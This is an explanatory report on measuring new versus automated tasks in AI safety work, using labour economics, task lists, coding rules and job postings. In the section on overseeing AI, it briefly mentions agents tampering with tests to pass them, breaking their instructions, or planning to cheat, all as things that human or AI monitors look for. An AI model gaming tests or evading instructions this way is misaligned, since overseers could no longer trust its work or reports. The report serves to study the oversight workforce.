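# Measuring Task Creation and Task Automation in AI Safety Work

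## What is measured, and why a head count cannot show it

A new technology changes work through task automation, which moves work from people to machines, and task creation, which produces work that nobody did before. Economists have long studied both in factories, farms and offices. The same questions now arise in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because its researchers have begun to hand parts of their own work to AI. The forum post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes two degrees of automation. "Pipeline automation" hands over a process that people designed, such as running a fixed set of safety tests on each new model, while "research automation" hands over the research itself, including the choice of ideas. A count of the people in the field does not show whether they have lost tasks, gained new ones, or both.

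### Tasks, jobs and AI safety work

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable output, such as a working script for an experiment or a written judgement on whether a model is fit for release. A skill is the ability a worker brings to the task. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of producing a shirt. The tasks include designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the result, and either people or machines can do each one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides AI research into thinking of ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging code), running them, and analysing the results.

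A job is a bundle of such tasks. AI safety jobs cover research, engineering, evaluation and policy. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article, describes recent vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wants researchers who can design experiments on whether an AI system follows human intentions, and who can develop ways for people to understand and supervise its decisions. Anthropic wants people to check models for worrying behaviour before release. Its sample project is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then test how well the existing defences hold. Policy work includes writing the rules by which an organisation develops, evaluates and uses AI.

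The boundary of the field is harder to define. Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) reports a LinkedIn figure that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91 per cent in a year, and adds that AI safety is not a single profession. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) cites the same figure and gives as examples a child-safety policy strategist at Google and a compliance analyst at Anthropic. Someone interested only in research on controlling advanced AI would exclude the Google job. Including or excluding it is defensible, but the two totals will differ and may grow at different speeds, so a count of AI safety work means little unless whoever made it states which jobs it includes.

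### Displacement, reinstatement and scale

The two central terms come from Acemoglu and Restrepo. Displacement is the loss of human work when machines, here AI systems, take over tasks that people did. Reinstatement is the gain in human work when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Computers replaced some white-collar labour, but they also created new work in programming, database design and computer security. In earlier work, the two economists found that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

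Some technology neither automates tasks nor creates new ones. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish both effects from those of tools that make workers more productive at tasks they already do. An AI assistant that helps a researcher write a clearer paper is such a tool, as long as the researcher still does the writing.

The scale effect is growth in all work, old and new, caused by more money or more demand for the output. Automation can cause some of this growth. When machines make part of the work cheaper, output rises, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. In AI safety, a larger grant can have a similar result without any change in technology.

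Displacement and reinstatement can be large and still cancel out. In the simplest case of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, all tasks lie on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the tasks above it. The labour share, which is the part of value added that goes to people's pay, equals *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I*, and new tasks raise *N*. With invented values of *N* = 1 and *I* = 0.4, the labour share is 0.6. If both rise by 0.2, the share is still 0.6, although machines have taken a third of the tasks that people used to do. Gross change counts the two movements separately, here 0.2 lost and 0.2 gained. Net change is the difference between them, here zero.

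*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes a ratio that calls for the same caution. The ratio is the paid hours that people spend on additional activities divided by the paid hours that automation has displaced, both counted from the same base year. A ratio above one means people have gained more hours than they lost. But ten hours gained against ten lost gives the same ratio as 4,000 against 4,000, so a reader needs both totals as well.

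### Three teams of ten

A hypothetical example shows what a head count misses. Three AI safety teams each have ten full-time members, four who write experiment code and six who do everything else. A year later, each team has fifteen members.

The funded team won a larger grant and hired more people for the same mix of work, so it now has six people writing code and nine doing the rest. The agent team gave the work of three of its four coders to AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. It moved those three people to reviewing the agents' output and hired five more reviewers. The merged team took in five people from the company's security department, which had just been renamed to include "AI safety", and they kept doing the same work as before.

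| Team (illustrative) | Before | After | Work lost to AI | Work gained in new tasks | More of the same work | Staff moved in under a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded team | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Agent team | 10 | 15 | −3 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged team | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

Only the agent team shows displacement or reinstatement, and its net gain of five hides a gross loss of three. Nobody in the merged team does anything new, and the company employs as many people as before. The budget would not help much either, because the agent team also has to pay five more salaries. A fourth team could lose three people's work to AI, gain three people's work in reviewing, and stay at ten, so its head count would show neither change.

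Real head counts have all of these problems. Chan and colleagues include the number of researchers among their proposed measures of automation because a company may need fewer people once AI does more of the work. They also list other factors that could change the number, including funding cycles, the labour market and changes of strategy. They add that, until AI can do everything, the tasks that still need people may delay all the others, which may make human labour more valuable. Staff numbers could then hold steady or rise while automation advances.

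Some of the new work may also go to people who are not on the payroll. Esposito and Zhang point out that the expert evaluation and annotation that AI companies buy to train their models is almost entirely contract work. (Both authors list an affiliation with micro1, which recruits experts for such work, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it.) If reviewers of AI agents also work on contract, a count of employees will show the loss of coding jobs but not the reviewing work that replaces them.

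### What counts as a loss or a gain

A new task counts as reinstatement only if people do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better, and they reserve the term "new tasks" for those that need labour. The distinction matters in AI safety because much of the new work is monitoring AI systems, and other AI systems can do some of it. Chan and colleagues observe that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable for human staff but is feasible for AI agents. Suppose a company starts checking every action its agents take. If a second AI system reads all the logs, the company has a new task but no new human work. If that system passes one log in a hundred to a person, only the hours that person spends on those logs count as reinstatement.

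*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) names several new oversight jobs, including "Agentic System Monitor" and "AI Quality Reviewer", and assumes that new work will make up for 50 to 80 per cent of the work lost. The paper describes this range as a plausible bound in line with earlier waves of automation and says that it was not directly measured. A list of job titles cannot narrow the range, because it does not show how many people will hold those jobs or how much of each job AI will do.

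Losses need the same care. An AI system that completes a task in a test has shown an ability, whereas displacement is a change in who does the work. Chan and colleagues warn that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, leave out much of what makes research hard: unclear goals, long projects, coordination between people. Cost matters too. In Esposito and Zhang's model an employer gives a task to AI only when the full price of an acceptable result, including failed attempts and human checking, is no higher than the price of having a person do it. If a person needs one hour at wage *w*, and AI needs computing worth *c* plus *v* hours of a person's time for review and correction, the condition is

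*c* + *wv* ≤ *w*.

Suppose a researcher costs $100 an hour and takes an hour to write a script. If AI writes it for $10 of computing and the researcher reviews it for half an hour, the total is $60 and the work goes to AI. If the review takes 57 minutes, the total is $105 and the researcher keeps the task, however well the AI scored in tests.

Even at $60, someone still spends half an hour reviewing the script, and that time can be counted in two ways. If review is a separate task, people have lost an hour of coding and gained half an hour of reviewing. If review is part of coding, they have lost half an hour and gained nothing. The net change is the same, but the gross losses and gains differ. It is better to count review separately because it has its own output, an approval or a list of faults, but it matters more to choose one method before measuring and keep to it.

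Losing one task does not determine what happens to a job either. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that labour markets price jobs, and that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a job's tasks. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance cites radiology as an example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, yet the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring in record numbers, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. Safety researchers who stop writing code but still choose the experiments and judge the results may be in a similar position. Their jobs would be less protected if employers could cheaply separate the judging from the rest of the work.

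### Who would act on the answer

Someone choosing a career would want to know which of the three teams is typical. If most growth resembles the funded team's, learning to write experiment code is worthwhile. If it resembles the agent team's, openings for coders are shrinking while the field grows, and practice in finding faults in an agent's work is more useful. If it resembles the merged team's, there are fewer openings than one would expect from the totals. Training programmes face the same choice for many people, and they set this year's syllabus for next year's jobs.

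Some advice to funders already depends on the answer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what people intend, and that the bottleneck is human judgement about which questions matter and how to state them precisely. He concludes that the field should stop funding people for their capacity to implement experiments. That may be right if the hours spent on implementation have disappeared. But if those hours are now spent checking agents, as in the agent team, a funder who follows the advice could cut funding for the reviewers.

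Companies need the gross figures to plan their oversight of AI. Chan and colleagues describe how automation can increase the amount of work that needs checking, because agents work faster than people and produce more, while giving a company a reason to employ fewer of the researchers who can check it. A company that saw only a steady total could miss that its reviewers were falling behind. Governments face related decisions about what to make companies report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

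### The data and the two confounders

Four sources of data can help measure task creation and automation. The basic one is a list of tasks as of a base date, which is used to judge whether later tasks are new. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has proposed a task list for AI research and development, where it says researchers have so far had to rely on proxies for automation. The level of detail in the list affects what counts as new. For example, engineers reviewed one another's code long before AI agents existed, so whether reviewing an agent's code is a new task depends on how finely the list describes reviewing. The second source is job postings, which list the duties employers are ready to pay for, often before anyone has the job. The third is records of how researchers spend their time, which can show whether hours have moved from one task to another. The fourth is counts of the people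 in the field, which are used to convert shares of time into amounts of work. Existing counts are estimates that vary with how their makers define the field.

Relabelled jobs, as in the merged team, and growth in funding, as in the funded team, can both make these data look like task creation when there is none. A duty-based count can catch relabelling because it sorts jobs by what the holder does, not by title. Acemoglu and Restrepo have a formal method for separating growth from changes in tasks across whole industries, but it needs industry statistics, which a field as small as AI safety does not have.

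## Listing the tasks and deciding which are new

Anyone compiling a dated task list for AI safety has to decide which work to include, how finely to divide it, and what date the list describes. These choices affect how many tasks later count as new, even if researchers do exactly the same work.

### Where AI safety work begins and ends

A workable rule is to sort tasks by what their output is for, because the activity itself often does not show whether a task belongs to AI safety. An engineer may watch a training run for a safety experiment in the morning and one for a commercial model in the afternoon, and do the same things in both. Under this rule, only the morning's work counts as safety work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes the related point that the abilities an AI system needs to run alignment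 experiments overlap heavily with those it needs for research on making AI more capable.

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three types. Empirical research is designing and running experiments. Conceptual research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the field is aiming for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for example by checking their training data or supervising them while they train. He describes empirical research as science and direct alignment work as engineering.

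Benchmark design is hard to classify. Researchers usually design benchmarks in the course of their experiments, and this is often the hardest part of the work, but Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual research because he can easily imagine AI taking over the rest of the experimental work but not this part. A task list should also separate benchmark design from the rest of the experimental work. If "evaluating a model" is a single entry and AI takes over running the tests, the list shows one partly automated task. If choosing what to measure and running the tests are separate entries, the list shows that AI has taken over the second while people still do the first.

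Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the types overlap, since a technique for direct work can also be the subject of an experiment. The types cover only alignment. A list for the whole field needs separate categories for policy work and for supervising systems already in use. Supervision is distinct from alignment because stopping a misbehaving agent prevents harm without making the agent more aligned.

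### How finely to divide the work

Economists usually take their tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do in about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", already covers nearly all technical AI safety work, so hardly any of that work could ever count as new.

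Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list, compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle at a leading AI company, and each has its own inputs and outputs. The categories contain subcategories, which together contain more than sixty tasks. The category "Run", for instance, might start from a benchmark with its supporting software and end with a set of results. Its three subcategories are monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the systems that serve users reliable. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge, and correcting them.

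The authors decided whether to split a task by asking whether AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely where the work takes "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do such work. They considered arranging the list by stage of model development but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages.

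Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the work while a person directs and reviews everything, and at 3 it does large parts of the work under close direction. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, people have little or no part in the task.

Epoch AI presents this as a first attempt and invites corrections. It calls the ratings quite subjective and notes that a list of tasks does not measure how well AI performs them. The list also describes research as people do it now, so it could miss progress that AI systems make by working differently. It covers research and development inside AI companies, so anyone measuring the wider safety field would have to add policy work. The list dates from June 2026, when AI agents were already in use, so any tasks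 that emerged with them would count as old.

The splitting rule also produces the most entries where automation is expected to proceed unevenly, and more entries give more chances to find something new. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them corrects for this. If six tasks out of sixty are new but take up 3 per cent of working time, the reported figure should be 3 per cent, with the 10 per cent share of tasks in a footnote.

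### Choosing the base date

For AI safety, the end of 2022 is a reasonable base date. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Esposito and Zhang start the AI era in the same quarter when they measure job flows. Researchers who list their 2022 tasks from memory in 2026 will most easily forget the ones that have since disappeared, so the list will understate displacement. Documents from the time, such as project reports, the methods sections of papers and job postings, are a better source.

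A list of present-day tasks does not rely on memory, but its baseline includes everything that has already changed. Both lists are worth making and freezing. The 2022 list gives an incomplete picture of what has changed so far, and the present-day list will allow a cleaner comparison in a few years.

### Rules that two coders can apply

Each entry in the task list should state what the worker starts with, does and produces. For example, an entry could be "Read the record of an agent's actions and report any that broke its instructions" rather than "Oversight of agents", which names no output. The entry should also record the earliest dated evidence that someone did the task and the older task it most resembles.

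Two people should then classify the same candidate tasks separately, without discussing them. Their raw rate of agreement will flatter them, because most candidates are old and two careless coders will often agree by calling everything old. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose, as an illustration, that they classify 100 candidates. Both call 12 new and 78 old, and they split on the other ten, five each way. They agree on 90 per cent. But each has called 17 candidates new, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.17² + 0.83², or about 72 per cent, and kappa is only 0.65. A coder who had called everything old would still have agreed with a colleague on 83 cases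 out of 100. The coders should go through the ten disputed cases, rewrite whichever rule caused the trouble and test it on fresh candidates, since agreement on cases they have already discussed proves little.

The rule for deciding what is new can greatly change the results. Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, used two partly independent procedures to find new occupational titles in official US catalogues. The procedures gave similar counts for the 2000 catalogue (840 and 814) but very different counts for the 1991 catalogue (830 and 89).

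An AI system can act as one of the coders if people check its labels. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which new job titles were linked to technology, and people who audited a random sample agreed with 95 per cent of its labels. That rate is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be near 50 per cent because the model labelled slightly more than half of the titles as technology-linked. The same rate would be less impressive for a rarely used label, because chance agreement would be higher.

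### How economists date new work

The US census asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Clerks sort the answers with an index of roughly 30,000 occupational titles. When a description that fits no existing title keeps turning up, they refer it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of this index to find the titles added between 1940 and 2018. The researchers used software to match similar wordings, then checked the results by hand to remove titles that the Census Bureau had only reworded. They kept a title only if it added a specialisation, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement. "Software applications developer" did not count, because the index already had "Software developer".

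The index does not show how many people hold each title, so the researchers used a method from Lin to estimate it. If an occupation has 200 titles and ten are new, the method assigns 5 per cent of its workers to new work. By this estimate, about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in titles that had entered the index since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs.

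Lin compares the 1965 and 1977 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a Labor Department catalogue, then the 1977 and 1991 editions, and finally the Census Bureau's indexes for 1990 and 2000. He used official conversion tables to remove 310 titles from the 1991 list that the department had only renamed or recoded. He estimates that 8.5 per cent of workers in 1980 did work missing from the 1965 catalogue, 8.2 per cent in 1990 did work missing from the 1977 catalogue, and 4.4 per cent in 2000 did work missing from the 1990 index. He warns against reading these figures as a trend, because the sources and methods changed. He has put his lists of new categories online for other researchers.

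Esposito and Zhang compare Lin's figures with shares for each decade that they calculated from the data behind *New Frontiers*. In those data, 3.8 per cent of work in 1990 was in job titles from the 1980s, and 11.4 per cent of work in 2000 was in job titles from the 1990s. That share tripled between 1990 and 2000, while Lin's fell by almost half.

Much of the gap between the two figures for 1990 comes from their different periods and catalogues. Lin's comparison spans 14 years and uses the Labor Department's catalogue, while the other spans ten years and uses the census index. The Census Bureau also added very few titles in 1990, which Autor and colleagues attribute in their 2026 paper to administrative priorities rather than a slowdown in new work. Titles from the 1980s that missed the 1990 edition were probably added in 2000, which lowered the 1990 figure and raised the 2000 one.

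The thin 1990 edition cannot explain the gap in 2000. Lin also compares census indexes for that decade, so it should have raised his figure too, but his is much lower. The more likely cause is the rule for what counts as new. Lin used Census Bureau documents to identify genuinely new titles, while Autor and colleagues matched wordings and judged the rest by hand. The 60 per cent figure is consistent with both series because it counts all the new titles added over eight decades since a single base date.

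Lin's estimate of how many people hold new titles is also weak. He tested his method on a 1971 survey that coded jobs in unusual detail, and found that new titles held more jobs than old ones in the same occupation, so the method might understate new work. The 2026 paper suggests that the method overstates new work. The paper matched confidential job descriptions, which people wrote in a large Census Bureau survey between 2011 and 2023, to the closest titles. It found 18.3 per cent of workers in titles introduced since 1970, while Lin's method gives about one in three. Lin's method assumes that a new title fills up immediately, but people move into new work gradually. The 60 per cent figure is therefore probably too high as well, though the assumption may cause less error for titles that have had decades to fill. For AI safety, this is the strongest reason to record hours per task rather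 than infer them from the number of entries on a list.

### Renamed, split off or done more often

The economists' rules carry over to tasks with one important change, which concerns work that existed before but was rare.

To catch a renamed task, a coder ignores the name and compares the task's inputs, actions, outputs and required knowledge with those of the entries on the base list. If an entry matches, the task is old. Lin could use official conversion tables for this step. AI safety has no such tables, so the coder needs the written description of each task.

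A task is a split if someone at the base date already did the work as a step in a larger task. Lin gives the example of the census, which separated lawyers and judges into two occupations after employment had grown, although both kinds of work were old. Similarly, if evaluators used to spend eight hours running tests and two hours writing up the results, and a team now gives the writing to a specialist, no new task has appeared. Work that has split off counts as new only if it needs a method, tool or body of knowledge that the older task did not. The title "Solar photovoltaic electrician", which entered the census index in 2018, meets that standard because the job requires skills specific to solar installations as well as ordinary electrical work.

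The last test, which checks whether people are merely doing a task more often, is stricter than the economists' own. Autor and colleagues note that a title can enter the index because a small market has grown, as with nail care. Sommeliers and mental-health counsellors existed before the index listed them, but there were too few to include. The same study found that new titles appear faster when demand for an occupation's output rises. This is a serious flaw when trying to separate reinstatement from the scale effect, because a large grant could make existing work look new in the same way.

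A coder should therefore not count a task as new if a dated document shows that someone did it as a distinct piece of work before the base date. This rule will leave few new tasks, because most work has some precedent. But AI may well have caused a once-rare task to grow, so the coder should label such a task "expanded" and report its hours separately. Readers who prefer the economists' broader definition can then add those hours to the total for new tasks.

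### Two cases from the oversight of AI

An AI agent's transcript records the commands it ran, the files it changed, and the results it got back. Reviewing a transcript to check whether the agent's code is correct is ordinary code review, except that an AI wrote the code. Reviewing it to judge whether the agent followed its instructions, or tampered with a test to pass it, is harder to classify as new or old. Engineers do not normally read a record of every step a colleague took, but security analysts read logs of what people did on company computers, and researchers who trained game-playing agents watched recordings of the agents' play.

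A coder using a coarse list would file all transcript review under "reading logs" and find nothing new. On a finer list, judging an agent's conduct is probably new, because the reviewer has to know how AI systems go wrong when they plan their own work, which neither precedent required in the same form. If a document from before the base date showed someone doing this for an AI agent, the task would be classified as "expanded" instead. This affects the totals, because if a reviewer spends three hours a week checking code in transcripts and two judging conduct, only the two hours can count as reinstatement.

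Monitoring a model's written reasoning resembles an earlier task. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor reads these steps for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat. In 2022, researchers were already prompting models to write out their steps and reading them to find where an answer had gone wrong. Monitoring instead produces a warning about what the model may be about to do, so it passes the tests for renaming and splitting. It counts as new unless an earlier example turns up.

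A new task may still bring little work for people. Cotton-Barratt counts supervising systems during training as direct alignment work that AI could do. If another model reads the system's output, people still have to judge the cases it flags, decide what it should look for and test whether it finds those things. Deciding what to look for resembles designing a benchmark, so it would be conceptual work in Cotton-Barratt's division.

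| Candidate task (base date: end of 2022) | Closest earlier task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checking code that an agent wrote | Reviewing a colleague's code | Renamed |
| Writing up evaluation results as a separate job | Last step of running an evaluation | Split off |
| Reading a model's reasoning to find its mistakes | The same task, on a smaller scale | Expanded |
| Judging from a transcript whether an agent kept to its instructions | Reading security logs; watching recordings of trained agents | Probably new |
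| Reading a model's reasoning for signs of a plan to cheat | Reading the reasoning to find mistakes | New, but AI may do most of it |

Using Epoch AI's June 2026 list as the base could change which tasks count as new. A coder might reasonably put the task of monitoring reasoning during training under "monitoring runs" and conclude that it was already on the list.

### Why catalogues record new work late

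New job titles normally enter the census index some time after the work begins, because clerks must see a description several times before they propose a new title. In an extreme case, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but the index had no entry for an airplane designer until 1950. Autor and colleagues checked the index against the frequency of titles in digitised books and found that the median new title entered the index in roughly the decade of its peak use or the one before, so titles are usually in the index by the time they are common. The newest edition that the 2026 paper could use dates from 2018, so any title that emerged between 2019 and 2023 is missing.

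Esposito and Zhang argue that such delays affect job gains more than job losses. When an established firm automates part of its work, the reduction soon appears in payroll data under existing occupations. New work is often done first by contractors, founders who do not pay themselves a wage, or employees who keep their old titles. Job losses therefore show up in the data before job creation, even when both are happening at the same time.

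Their historical evidence for this order is uneven. They compared American industries by how exposed their work was to automation, as measured by patents. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, employment at firms founded before 1977 had fallen behind by 4.95 per cent of the industry's 1978 total, with a standard error of 1.84. Newer firms in the more exposed industries later pulled ahead, by 5.94 points in 1998, but the standard error was 7.17, so the true gain could easily be zero. As the two economists say themselves, the early loss is well established but the later recovery is only suggestive.

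Esposito and Zhang also simulated how late recording affects the figures. In one simulation, AI becomes more efficient over about seven years, and paid hours fall at worst 0.23 per cent below where they would have been, then recover after 6.9 years. If hours in new activities take one to three years on average to reach the statistics, the recorded fall is 0.6 to 1.0 per cent and the recorded recovery comes after 7.7 to 11.7 years. The delays are assumed, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the problem. Data on American job flows up to early 2026 show no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. These data cannot test the argument either, because, as Esposito and Zhang point out, a gradual effect would look the same as no effect at this stage. Their argument is a good reason to distrust an early finding of net loss, but it does not show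 that the missing gains exist.

AI safety is small enough for one team to update its task list every six months, whereas the census takes a decade to update its own. The team should date each task from the first evidence that someone did it, not from the day it was added to the list, and correct earlier totals when older evidence turns up. Some of that evidence will come from job postings, because a researcher can extract the duties they list and date them. Until that evidence is in, the number of new tasks recorded for the most recent year is best treated as a minimum.

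A late catalogue leaves out new work, while Lin's estimate of employment in new titles overstates it by assuming that these titles fill immediately. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Following a task after it appears

People may not keep a new task for long, which is another reason for short intervals between updates. Suppose human reviewers spend no time on agents' transcripts in 2024, 1,000 hours in 2025, and 300 hours in 2026, after an AI system has taken over the first reading. Human work on the task rises by 1,000 hours and then falls by 700, but a comparison of only 2024 and 2026 would show a gain of 300 and no loss. If the AI system had taken over the whole task by 2026, the comparison would show no change.

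Job-title catalogues are of little help here because the Census Bureau does not systematically remove titles that have died out, since they may occasionally return. Autor and colleagues conclude that the index cannot measure obsolescence. In books, the use of a new title typically falls by 20 to 50 per cent in the three to five decades after it enters the index. Pay also hints that new work loses its advantage. In the 2026 paper, workers in titles from 2000–2018 earned 4.7 log points (a little under 5 per cent) more than comparable workers in titles that existed by 1970. The premium was 1.6 log points for titles from 1980–1999 and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. Older new work may once have paid better, or the newest may be better paid by nature, and the paper cannot fully separate the two explanations.

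A coder can use Epoch AI's ratings to rate each new task on a safety task list when it first appears and again at every update, and record the hours people spend on it. Those hours can fall because AI now does the task or because nobody does it any more, so the list needs to distinguish the two. For example, Epoch AI observes that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their results if they have other ways of communicating with each other. In that case, the work of writing memos would disappear rather than pass to AI.

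The move from 3 to 4 on the scale needs particular attention, because a person stops directing the work closely and starts supervising it. When review is counted separately, the person's remaining hours belong to another entry, so a coder who looks only at the original task will record too large a loss of hours. For example, if an AI system takes over reading transcripts, someone may have to check a sample of its decisions. This checking should go through the same tests as any other candidate for a new task. It may turn out to be an old task, since people have long checked samples of what automatic classifiers decide.

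## Reading tasks out of job postings

Most job postings are dated, so a collection of them can help show when a new task appeared and how quickly demand for it is growing. The duties are mixed in with details about the employer, pay and benefits, so an analyst has to extract them, match them to the task list and check how often the matches are wrong.

### Collecting postings and removing duplicates

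AI safety is a small field, so an analyst can collect most postings directly from employers' careers pages. Specialist job boards help to find employers the analyst has missed, but they are a poor source of text because they can duplicate postings and leave out tasks. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, so adding up the three boards would count many jobs more than once. In May 2026, Effective Altruism also used an AI-written summary of an OpenAI safety role that gave four areas of work. A fuller copy of the posting has a fifth: developing technical ways to check that the parties to a future AI safety agreement comply with it.

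Employers edit postings without notice, so the analyst should save the full text of each posting with the date of the copy and check it again every month or so. In 2026, OpenAI's role on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, had at least three titles. Job sites listed it as *Researcher, Loss of Control* and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness*, and by October the company's own site listed it as *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. The dates on job sites are unreliable too. In July one site marked its copy of the posting as two days old, but a June copy on another site already had newer wording, which OpenAI was still using in October. An analyst who trusted these dates would put the edits in the wrong order.

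Job sites also republish one another's entries. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, a posting for people who look for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. On 16 June one job site advertised it as a full-time, permanent job "posted today". Two days later another site listed it as 23 days old, which dates it to 26 May. The analyst should treat entries with the same employer, place and duties as one posting and keep the earliest date.

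That comparison should include only the duties. Suppose two postings of 1,000 words each share 800 words about the employer and its benefits, and describe completely different work in the remaining 200. They share 800 of 1,200 distinct words, or 67 per cent, and a program might discard one as a duplicate. If the program compares only the duties, the overlap is zero. This is a risk with OpenAI's postings, because *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* opens with almost the same description of the team as the role on self-improvement. When an employer rewrites the duties of a job it is already advertising, the analyst should save a new version of the old posting, not add a vacancy.

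### From text to tasks

In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a small language model to extract duties from job postings and published the instructions they gave it. The model had to list three to ten tasks per posting, include only work that the text stated or clearly implied, and leave out pay, benefits, qualifications and company information.

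Requiring between three and ten tasks per posting would cause trouble in AI safety. OpenAI's October posting has seven areas of work and five general duties, so the model would have to drop or merge some. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for people with ideas about controlling future AI agents lists no duties, and a model that must return three tasks may invent them. Allowing any number of tasks, including zero, is better, as is storing the original sentence beside each task so a person can check it.

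Searching for keywords is quicker but less accurate. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, took a sample of postings that mention AI and sorted them by theme. Only 52 per cent were mainly about developing or using AI, while 13.6 per cent were about AI tools for recruitment. The AI Security Institute's own postings include a standard paragraph on how its hiring team may use AI to summarise applications, which a keyword search could count as a duty. Even an unusual phrase such as "recursive self-improvement" can mislead. It appears in both the safety role and OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, but the latter has a different purpose, as it is for a team that builds AI systems to speed up and eventually conduct the company's research.

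The next step is to match each duty to an entry on the task list. Text embeddings can do this by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program then picks the closest entry. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, used embeddings to match the language of 155 million job advertisements to O\*NET. They released their tools as the Job Ad Analysis Toolkit, and argue that specialised embedding models are generally more accurate than general-purpose language models.

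A program that matches each task in a posting to the closest entry in a task list will always find one, however poor the match. If an employer asks for someone to judge whether an AI agent kept to its instructions, the program may put this under "reading security logs" and so count a new task as an old one. The analyst should set a minimum similarity and send everything below it to the human coders, who can apply the tests for a new task. Alternatively, the analyst can give a language model the whole task list and ask it to choose an entry or answer "none of these".

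Whichever method the analyst chooses, they should use the same model version for every year's postings. A newer model might recognise a duty that an older one missed, and the figures would then show growth that had not occurred. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the same models on postings from 2021 to 2025.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

People should check a sample of the results by hand. Bolger, Cherupalli and colleagues, who studied which job tasks create cyber risk, had people code the tasks first and then evaluated an automated classifier. The same order works for postings, because coders who saw the program's answers first would tend to agree with them.

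The comparison gives two error rates for each duty. The true positive rate is the share of postings containing the duty that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of postings without the duty that it flags anyway. The flagged share is a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives

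true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and flags 12 per cent of postings in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. The corrected shares are 0.02 / 0.75, or about 3 per cent, and 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27 per cent. The duty therefore becomes ten times as common, rather than the two and a half times implied by the raw figures.

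The tenfold figure is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the coders estimated that rate from 200 postings without the duty, its standard error would be about two percentage points. The corrected shares would be 5 and 29 per cent at a rate of 0.08, and zero and 25 per cent at a rate of 0.12. The increase stays between 23 and 25 percentage points, but the ratio between the two years ranges from about five and a half to infinity. An analyst should therefore report the change in percentage points and avoid claims such as "ten times as common" when the first share is close to zero.

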